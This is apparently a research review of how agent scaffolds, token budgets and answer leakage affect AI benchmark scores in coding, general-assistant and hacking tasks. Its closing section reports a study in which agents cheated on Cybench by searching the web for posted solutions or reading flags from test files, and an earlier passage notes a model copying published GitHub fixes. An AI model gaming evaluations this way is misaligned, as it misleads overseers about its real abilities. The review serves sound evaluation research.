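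## Do scaffolds still change the scores of models from 2026?

Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold still matters. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice among leading models does. Liu and Han found in October 2026 that replacing one widely used scaffold with another changed about as many results as rerunning the same scaffold did. Both teams ran controlled experiments on SWE-bench Verified but compared different kinds of scaffold.

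### Large gaps on public leaderboards

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, solved 45.9% of them in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues take both figures from a leaderboard published by Morph, a vendor. The 9.5-point difference between scaffolds is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standard scaffold.

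A gap of 9.5 points on 731 tasks is too large to be luck, but it may not come from the scaffold alone. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. It also reports that one leading model, with internet access, copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. A scaffold that makes browsing easy could therefore score higher on the original benchmark without helping the model write more fixes of its own.

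Models stronger than o4-mini also scored far lower in one scaffold than in another on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 50 tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent but only 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. These results show that an unsuitable scaffold can greatly lower a strong model's score, but they are little help in choosing between two scaffolds that both suit the task.

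A low score sometimes results from a problem in the adapter, the code that passes a benchmark's tasks to a scaffold and collects the answers. Liu and Han cite a comparison of five scaffolds on one model, in which scores spanned 27.4 points. One of those scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one, a difference about twice the spread among the five scaffolds. An evaluator who used only the minimal adapter would have reported that the scaffold was very weak.

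Smaller faults of this kind are easy to miss. OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold, downloads its search program on first use, which fails when the agent has no internet access. Liu and Han installed the program in advance. Without it, OpenCode scored 11 points lower with one model on their hardest tasks. Dan and colleagues found that OpenCode and another scaffold, Pi, used a different copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, than the grader did. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with the wrong copy, so the grader crashed and the attempt counted as a failure.

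### An experiment that found large effects

Zhang and colleagues built three scaffolds and ran three models in each, twice, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold had long tool descriptions and did not retry failed tool calls, compress old output or check the work. The improved one shortened the descriptions, compressed old output and retried failed calls. The full one also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Every attempt had a limit of 50 steps.

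| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Gain from minimal to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 |

The best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5.0 points apart within any one scaffold. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the scaffold accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model. They also compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds, and the order of the models reversed in six of the nine comparisons.

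Zhang and colleagues' design made a large ratio likely. They chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, so the differences between models were bound to be small, and they deliberately made the minimal scaffold weak. The 50-step limit may also have widened the gaps between scaffolds, because it penalises those that waste steps. On the hardest tasks in Liu and Han's experiment, where the limit was 300, agents running GLM-5.3-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged between 55 and 141 steps, depending on the scaffold, although Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code needed fewer than 40.

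Three of the six reversals are also weak evidence, because they depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt in 200. The gains from the minimal to the full scaffold are better evidence, since they are large and all three models show them. They measure how much scores rise when a weak scaffold is substantially improved.

### How much a score moves by chance

A scaffold comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how much a score varies between identical runs. Liu and Han measured this with reruns. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the shell-only mini-SWE-agent. They used the released versions and gave the agents no internet access. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified each combination solved. Where a cell has several numbers, each is from a separate run.

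| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 | 19, 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

(Technical faults removed two tasks from the first Claude Code run of Qwen3.8-27B and one from its second OpenCode run.)

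In the first round, Tencent's HY4-Preview solved 26 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 21 in OpenCode, a gap of 11 points. In the second round, it solved 24 in all three scaffolds.

Liu and Han counted how many tasks flipped from solved to failed, or the reverse, between two runs. At the median, a rerun flipped 13% of the hard tasks, and so did switching scaffolds. Switching models flipped 26%. The total score changes much less, because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel.

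If two runs differ only by chance, each task on which they disagree is equally likely to favour either run. When they disagree on a share f of n tasks, their scores typically differ by about √(f/n). With f = 0.13, that is 5.4 percentage points on 45 tasks and 1.7 on 445. A gap needs to be about twice as large before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Only tasks that one scaffold solves and the other fails can show which scaffold is better, and a set of 45 tasks usually has about six of them. If the same scaffold solved all six, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance would be 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. With only five such tasks, the probability would be 0.06 even if the same scaffold solved them all. Liu and Han calculate that a true difference of 13 points would pass this test only about half the time on 45 tasks.

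The number of tasks needed to detect a true difference d is approximately

n = (1.96√f + 0.84√(f - d²))² / d².

The constants are the standard ones for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With Liu and Han's disagreement rate of 14% (f = 0.14) and a difference of 5 points (d = 0.05), the formula gives about 440 tasks. By their exact calculation, which is slightly stricter, 447 tasks can detect a difference of 5.2 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would take roughly 2,700 tasks, more than five times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. Running each scaffold several times reduces the number of tasks needed, because averaging removes some of the noise.

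A single round of testing can show a statistically significant difference between scaffolds that disappears when another round is included. On 445 easier tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other in the first round. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a statistically significant gap. Over both rounds, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

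### Swapping one working scaffold for another

On the hard tasks, the three scaffolds' average scores across the seven models were within 1.5 points of one another. Liu and Han also ran four of the models on the larger set, which gives twelve comparisons between pairs of scaffolds on the same model. In eight of them, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction, at 90% confidence.

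The scaffolds did not seem to be good at different tasks, either. Liu and Han looked at 12 cases, from two models, in which only one of a pair of scaffolds solved a task in each round. The same scaffold solved it both times in five cases, and the successful scaffold changed in the other seven. Agents also edited nearly the same files when the scaffold changed as when the run was repeated, but changing the model detectably shifted which files they edited.

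The result held outside software repair, although Liu and Han tested only one model there. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds differed by less than 2 points. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one round and last in the next. The scaffold affected cost more clearly. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

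Other teams have found that vendors' own scaffolds bring little or no advantage. Williams, Farris and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Serve*, wrote 53 tasks based on recent changes to SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. They ran each of the two best models three times in mini-SWE-agent and three times in its developer's scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 5 solved 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 69.8% in Claude Code. The gaps are three and nine attempts out of 159, so neither is strong evidence that the minimal scaffold is better, but they are evidence against a large advantage for the vendors' scaffolds. By comparison, the scores of the 11 models they ran in mini-SWE-agent differed by up to 40 points.

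Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three scaffolds on the 642 tasks in their corrected version of SWE-bench Pro.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

They calculate that the scaffold explains 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeds, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Most of the rest is variation from run to run. The 0.3% corresponds to a spread of three points between the scaffolds, which scored 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2% averaged over the three models. This spread explains very little of the variance between individual attempts because nearly all of them succeed whatever the scaffold. The high scores also leave little room for a difference between scaffolds with the two stronger models.

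Dan and colleagues found that the model explained about nine times as much variance as the scaffold, while Zhang and colleagues found that the scaffold explained 7.8 times as much as the model. These ratios depend on what each team compared, so neither is a general measure of how much scaffolds matter. Zhang and colleagues used closely matched models and one deliberately weak scaffold. Dan and colleagues used three working scaffolds and included Inkling, which scored about eight points below the other models on average. The points gained from a particular change are easier to interpret than either ratio.

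Those gains suggest that two different changes have been reported under one name. Giving a model tools, feedback and enough steps when it lacked them or could not use them still produces very large gains, as it did with Naptime and SWE-agent, and so does repairing a broken connection. Replacing one working scaffold with another usually changes a strong model's score by a few points, often too few to distinguish from chance. For example, Liu and Han cite a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, on which one model's scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds, while the scores of twelve models in one scaffold spanned 16.8 points.

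### When two working scaffolds differ

Some combinations of model and scaffold are still much better or worse than others. On the larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, a gap too large to dismiss as chance. Liu and Han traced at least part of the gap to a limit on the length of a single reply. Qwen sometimes reached the limit while still reasoning. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed.

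Liu and Han tested this explanation by raising OpenCode's limit from about 32,000 tokens to 131,000 on the affected tasks. Successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 of 146, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. Adding Claude Code's prompt to OpenCode brought a smaller gain that could also be chance. When they reran the affected tasks with that prompt, Qwen needed the higher limit in only 15% of attempts, so whether it hit the original limit was partly due to chance.

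OpenCode did well with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solving 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each round, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, an average gap of 14 percentage points. On the larger set the gap was under two points. The 14-point gap probably overstates the true effect, because it is the largest of 21 noisy differences that Liu and Han calculated on the hard tasks. Still, the differences between OpenCode and the other scaffolds varied more from model to model than chance would readily explain, so an evaluator who tested scaffolds on only one of these models would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

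### General-assistant questions

The strongest evidence that scaffolds still matter for leading models comes from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds, with the hypotheses and analysis plan registered before data collection. The first scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. The second had the same model plan, act and rate progress in three separate roles. The third had the model write a plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt. Each model had three attempts at 53 easier and 86 harder questions.

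The table shows the gap in points between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. A technical error ended some attempts by Anthropic's models, so Starace calculated the gaps both with and without those attempts.

| Model | Easier questions, errors left out | Harder questions, errors left out | Harder questions, errors counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
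| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Anthropic's three models followed that pattern on the easier questions. But the strongest of them, Opus 4.7, had the largest gap between scaffolds on the harder questions, scoring 56% in ReAct and 84% with the three roles.

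That 28-point gap is the most favourable estimate, because it leaves out the attempts hit by the error and so assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. The error came from a message in Anthropic's web-fetching service that the connecting software could not interpret, and it mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds. Counting all the affected attempts as failures gives a gap of 14 points. The true gap is probably somewhere in between, and both figures are far larger than most of the gaps Liu and Han found in coding.

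The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct gave the model a web browser to operate, while the two structured scaffolds gave it a search tool and a text editor. Opus 4.7's gain may therefore come partly from easier access to the web. Starace notes that the structured scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them is cleaner. These two scaffolds gave Opus 4.7 similar results on the harder questions. Haiku 4.5, however, scored only 22.6% on the easier questions when it had to plan before executing, about 23 points below its score with its best scaffold.

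Another difference from the coding studies is that Starace turned off the models' built-in reasoning to control costs. A scaffold that makes the model plan might then supply something the model would otherwise do by itself. Liu and Han tested this, with mixed results. Without built-in reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lost 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but gained 2 to 3 points in the other scaffolds, a gain well within chance. The small gaps in Starace's table are also hard to interpret, because the best of three scores minus the worst can never be negative, and chance alone would produce a gap of a few points.

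### Hacking and time horizons

In May 2026, in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues ran one model in five scaffolds on 33 of the 40 Cybench challenges. Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, the company behind both CAI and the model they used, alias2-mini. They chose a model of middling ability because a leading one would solve most of the easier challenges in any scaffold, hiding the differences between scaffolds.

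| Scaffold | Challenges solved (of 33) |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 |
| Codex | 15 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 |
| GCAI, a small scaffold partly written by a language model | 10 |
| CAI | 7 |

CAI was the best-placed AI agent in Palisade's first competition a year earlier, but it came last here. It ran 386 commands across all the challenges, compared with 8,370 for Claude Code. CAI limits the cost and number of turns in each attempt, which may explain much of its low score.

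Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that scaffolds complement one another, because four of them together solved 17 challenges, two more than the best one alone. But both extra challenges came from GCAI, so the counts imply that Claude Code and Codex solved the same 15 challenges, including all seven that CAI solved. Claude Code therefore solved everything CAI did and eight more, which is unlikely to be chance. GCAI solved two challenges that Claude Code missed, while Claude Code solved seven that GCAI missed, a difference that chance could produce. GCAI's developers had also kept only the versions that scored better on Cybench training tasks, so it may suit this benchmark better than new challenges.

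The team also ran the four scaffolds side by side and let them share their findings. Together they solved 19 challenges, compared with 15 for Claude Code alone. Running four agents gives four attempts, so the fairer comparison is with the same four running in parallel without sharing, which solved 17. A difference of two challenges is weak evidence that sharing helped.

The scaffold also affects forecasts that depend on agent scores. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model can complete half the time. Starace points out that METR's researchers spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others. The researchers treat their estimates as reasonable lower bounds, since better elicitation could raise them a great deal.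 Some of the difference between two models' time horizons could therefore reflect unequal work on their scaffolds.

### Has tool use moved into the model?

The gaps in coding may be small because developers now train models to search files, edit code and recover from errors, so the models need less help from the scaffold. If so, removing a scaffold's special tools should hurt newer models less. In 2024, removing the edit command from SWE-agent lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by more than two-fifths. Liu and Han ran similar tests on Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. The model solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks with the unmodified scaffold, 36 and 37 in two runs without the editing tools, 34 without the shell, and 34 with a version of Claude Code from a year earlier.

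This is good evidence that Opus 5 can work around a missing tool, at least in software repair, but it does not show that training is the reason. The model could also have seen these public projects and their fixes during training, and a model that remembers a repair needs less help from any scaffold. Memory is less likely to be the full explanation because Williams and colleagues tested changes that developers had made since December 2025 and still found no advantage for the vendors' scaffolds. But the two models they compared were also recent, and they acknowledge that the models could have seen the code.

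There is little evidence that models do best in their own developer's scaffold, as they should if they had learned to use tools mainly there. Opus 5 did no better in Claude Code on SWE-Serve, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own scaffold and 19 to 23 in the other three. On the larger set, Opus 5.5 scored about two points higher in Claude Code than in the others, but the lead was not significant after Liu and Han corrected for the number of comparisons.

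Training can also make a model depend more on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained further on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the original models varied far less. Practice with many tools may instead make a model more adaptable. Scaffolds can also still help small models and models working under tight limits. In another experiment that Liu and Han cite, better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when it could take in only 20,000 tokens at a time.

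The GAIA results fit the training explanation least well, since Opus 4.7 gained more from a structured scaffold on hard questions than Sonnet 4.6 did. The baseline's different web tools and the disabled reasoning could account for this difference. Running Starace's three scaffolds with the same tools and with reasoning turned on would show whether the difference remains.

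## How much does a larger token budget raise the score?

Every agent test also limits how long the agent can work. Naptime stopped at 16 steps, and doubling that limit raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 16 points. Evaluators now often set the limit in tokens instead. Test-time compute is the computing an agent uses during a test rather than during training. Raising the token limit beyond the usual setting has raised scores by an average of 0.3 to about 12 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

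### How a budget stops an agent

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that an agent working on code uses, on average, about 1,200 times as many tokens as a model in a multi-turn chat about code, mainly because the scaffold keeps resending the history. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history. The model processes 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 1.6 million over 40 steps and 6.5 million over 80. A budget of 2.5 million would stop this agent after 49 steps. If the repair needed 55, the grader would record the same failure as for an agent that could not make the repair at all.

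Chance also affects whether an attempt hits the token limit. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites evidence that token use can differ by a factor of 30 between two runs with the same setup.

### The March study of hacking tasks

In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cybersecurity abilities, each gave agents much larger budgets than usual on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the experiment. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both compressed older history so that long attempts would fit in the models' context windows. They compared models released in November 2025 with earlier ones.

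Success rates kept rising with the token budget, and rose more for the newer models. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each equal gain takes twice as many tokens as the last. AISI also gave a hypothetical example in which a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens reaches 30% at 50 million.

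AISI acknowledged that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely and that it couldn't separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

### The later study of several domains

AISI's researchers then tested whether the pattern held outside hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks with the same ReAct scaffold. In five of the ten attempts at each task, the model received feedback on whether each answer it submitted was correct. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right. This rule is generous because it builds something like pass@k into a single attempt.

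The table shows how much the average score rose beyond the largest budget in common use.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
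| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 tasks, and the gain varied widely among models. The software-engineering gains are much smaller than those in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, which puts the improvement on TerminalBench and SWE-bench Pro at about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The two results are compatible because they measure gains from different starting budgets. Some evaluators stop agents on these benchmarks at under a million tokens, which greatly understates what the agents can do, but raising a budget that is already 16 million on SWE-bench Pro adds very little.

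The way failed attempts ended supports this reading. When McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether their answers were right, 39% of failures on TerminalBench came from running out of tokens. On SWE-bench Pro, only about 1% did, and nearly all the rest ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same rejected answer. Dan and colleagues later found many faulty tasks in that benchmark, so some of those answers may have been right, and a larger budget would not have helped them pass a faulty test.

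### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve it. The data covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's hacking tasks. The relation follows a power law,

tokens ≈ c × T^b,

where T is the human time, c is a constant and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the tokens by between 1.6 and 2. AISI's own rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These round numbers rise faster than the fitted law allows. A working week is 2,400 minutes, so even with b = 1 it should need 2,400 times as many tokens as a minute, not a million times as many.

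A fixed token budget cuts off long tasks first because they need more tokens. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a 2.5-million-token limit would have given every agent a completion score of zero.

A large token budget was not enough by itself to complete the attack. With up to 100 million tokens, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before the limit, which McFadyen and colleagues attribute to a lack of ability.

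The law describes the agents tested so far, and the minimum can fall as models improve. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six hacking tasks longer than eight hours, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. It succeeded on every attempt at the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more tokens because a task is longer from spending more on the same amount of work. If an agent uses no more tokens per hour a human would need on a long task than on a short one, a large budget for a 20-hour task doesn't show that the agent works inefficiently.

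### A worked example

A modest rise in the solve rate can produce a huge rise in the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR fits a logistic curve of success against human task time and reads off the time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The curve can be written as

ln(p / (1 - p)) = a - b × log₂(T),

where p is the chance of success, T is the human time in hours, and a and b are constants to be fitted (this b is unrelated to the one in the power law).

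Suppose that with 2.5 million tokens, an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts at one-hour tasks and 40 of 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks. At one hour, log₂(T) is zero, so a = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Eight hours is three doublings, so b = (2.20 + 0.41) / 3 = 0.87. Setting p to 0.8 gives log₂(T) = (2.20 - 1.39) / 0.87 = 0.93, so the horizon is 1.9 hours.

Now suppose the evaluator raises the token limit to 50 million, and 5 more of the one-hour attempts and 45 more of the eight-hour attempts succeed.

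| Token limit | One-hour tasks | Eight-hour tasks | All tasks | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 90% | 40% | 65% | 1.9 hours | 5.8 hours |
| 50 million | 95% | 85% | 90% | 14.6 hours | 158 hours |

The same model's solve rate has risen by 25 points, but its 80% horizon is nearly eight times as long. These numbers are invented, but the increase in horizon resembles the one AISI reports for the best current models on its hacking tasks, from roughly 2 hours to 14.

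The example also shows why such horizons are unreliable. If 83 of the eight-hour attempts had succeeded instead of 85, the 80% horizon would be 10.9 hours. The 50% horizon of 158 hours, almost four working weeks, means very little because it is extrapolated from tasks no longer than a working day. AISI's longest hacking task took 12 hours as of May, so unless it has added longer ones, its 14-hour figure is also an extrapolation.

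### Newer models and trend lines

Newer models generally gain more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models task by task on six benchmarks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six and solved them more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. A newer model can often use extra tokens to finish a task on which an older one has stopped making progress.

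A larger token budget also makes progress look faster. Forecasters plot time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. A larger budget can raise that line, but it makes the line steeper only if newer models' horizons grow by a larger factor than older models' do. AISI found that, for the leading models of the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's article *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

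AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens, using models released from late 2024 to February 2026. The estimate dropped sharply even with the budget unchanged, so much of the fall to 40 or 50 days comes from the choice of models and dates. The steeper line also depends on horizons at 50 million tokens, where the estimates are least reliable. AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks.

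The evidence that newer models use tokens better is mixed. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, looks at models from several release periods. It reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among ten separate attempts, instead of using it for one long attempt, helped less as models improved. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did worse with the budget split.

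### Where extra tokens stop helping

MIRI found a plateau in every release period. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that two models gained almost nothing when their budget rose from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens. Nearly all of their successes came on InterCode, and most took far fewer than 2.5 million tokens. InterCode's high-school challenges are much easier than the hacking tasks that take agents tens of millions of tokens, so a plateau on one benchmark is poor evidence of a plateau on another.

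*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) covers a wider range of budgets, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, with four agent systems on four benchmarks. Every system kept improving across that range, but past a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens raised scores by less than the one before.

An agent also needs a way to tell whether its work is right. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that running many attempts in parallel brought limited gains because the ten models tested often could not tell which of their answers were correct. AISI found the largest gains where an agent could check its work by running code or testing an exploit.

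### The case for a fixed budget

AISI still tracks progress in hacking with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and says that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the best models solve so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. A common limit also makes models easier to compare. *CT0* (2026) argues that a Cybench score published without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model". It points out that OpenAI reports Cybench as pass@12, which cannot fairly be compared with another model's score from one attempt with a fixed budget.

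METR (2026) sensibly suggests that reporting a score at one budget is enough if the agent's score levels off at a modest cost. If the score is still rising, the evaluator needs to report how it changes with spending.

For someone paying for the work, the score at a realistic price matters more than the best possible score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested models on 39 Cybench hacking challenges and on 31 questions from a defensive exercise, in which the agent investigates an attack by searching security logs. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the hacking challenges with a spending limit of $0.80 each and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. On the defensive questions, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Paying for a better model raised the score more, as Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% on those questions.

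A model that costs more to run can also score lower. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 45.8% for $326 in total, while Claude Opus 4.7 in the same scaffold cost 3.6 times as much and scored 40.5%.

### Choosing a budget

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On one challenge involving a misused encryption scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at an average cost of $3.81 per attempt, or $224 per success. Many attackers could afford $224, even though a 1.7% success rate makes the model look barely able to do the task. The measure is less useful when one failed attempt would alert the defenders.

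On a second challenge, the model succeeded in about 4.2% of attempts, at $965 per success. Successful attempts cost $7.15 on average, compared with $40.18 for all attempts, because failures tended to run until they hit the limit. If stopping every attempt at $15 had lost none of the successes, each success would have cost at most about $360.

AISI suggests calculating the cost per success at a series of token limits and choosing the limit where it is lowest. The cost per success is high at very low limits because few attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that still fail.

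That is the right limit for someone who wants to use as few tokens as possible per solved task, but it can miss a model's best performance. Beyond the dip, a higher limit may still produce more successes, each using more tokens than the average so far. To find the best performance, McFadyen and colleagues instead check the slope at the end of the curve. They subtract the score at half the budget from the score at the full budget and divide by log₁₀(2), which gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything below one point as weak growth. A score that rises from 60% to 61.5% over the last doubling is still gaining 5 points per tenfold increase, so the limit is too low. By this test, 10 million tokens were too few for all six models on TerminalBench, and 50 million were too few for all ten on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks.

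AISI is working on a similar rule, which it calls a minimum informative budget. This is the budget beyond which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. Checking for that point across a whole suite is expensive, even though AISI's attempts at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average.

A cheaper way is to record when each attempt succeeds and then work out what the score would have been under lower limits. *Beyond Success Rate* uses this method because it compares the same attempts under different limits. However, the method can't show what would happen above the original limit, and METR notes that an agent told to expect a smaller budget might have worked differently.

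Short runs may also help predict the results of long ones. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million tokens. It remained hard to predict which tasks a new generation would be the first to solve.

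## When does a higher score not mean greater capability?

A larger token budget raises a score because the agent completes more of the task. Other changes can raise a score without making the agent better at the skill being tested. Project Naptime found that any model could pass some of Meta's tests by making the program stop without reaching the planted bug. A score can also mislead if the agent finds the answer through its tools, if developers tune a scaffold on the same tasks they report results on, or if the scaffold makes the difficult decisions itself.

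### Answers found through the tools

Most hacking benchmarks reuse challenges from past competitions, and contestants post their solutions online. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode measured how often agents look for these solutions. They ran 22 models from seven developers on the 23 medium-difficulty challenges in Cybench, giving each agent a command line, Python and web search tools. They counted an agent as cheating if it searched for the solution to its particular challenge or looked for the flag in the test's own files, but not if it searched for a general technique. A language model reviewed every transcript, a program looked for signs the model had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

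When the prompt did not mention cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) showed signs of cheating. Excluding those, the pass rate was 26.1%. One model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, never tried to cheat and passed no tasks. The models used web searches in 161 of the 167 cases of cheating, so most of it depended on internet access that the evaluators had provided.

Kouremetis and colleagues then repeated the test with two different instructions. In the milder version, they told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately. In the stricter one, they listed the forbidden actions and warned that a flag found by using them would count as a failure.

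| Instruction about cheating | Passes | Pass rate | Clean passes | Clean pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 41.5% | 132 | 26.1% |
| Mild (21 models) | 204 | 42.2% | 174 | 36.0% |
| Strict | 185 | 36.6% | 174 | 34.4% |

(The second row leaves out Grok 4.20, which gave up on most tasks almost immediately.)

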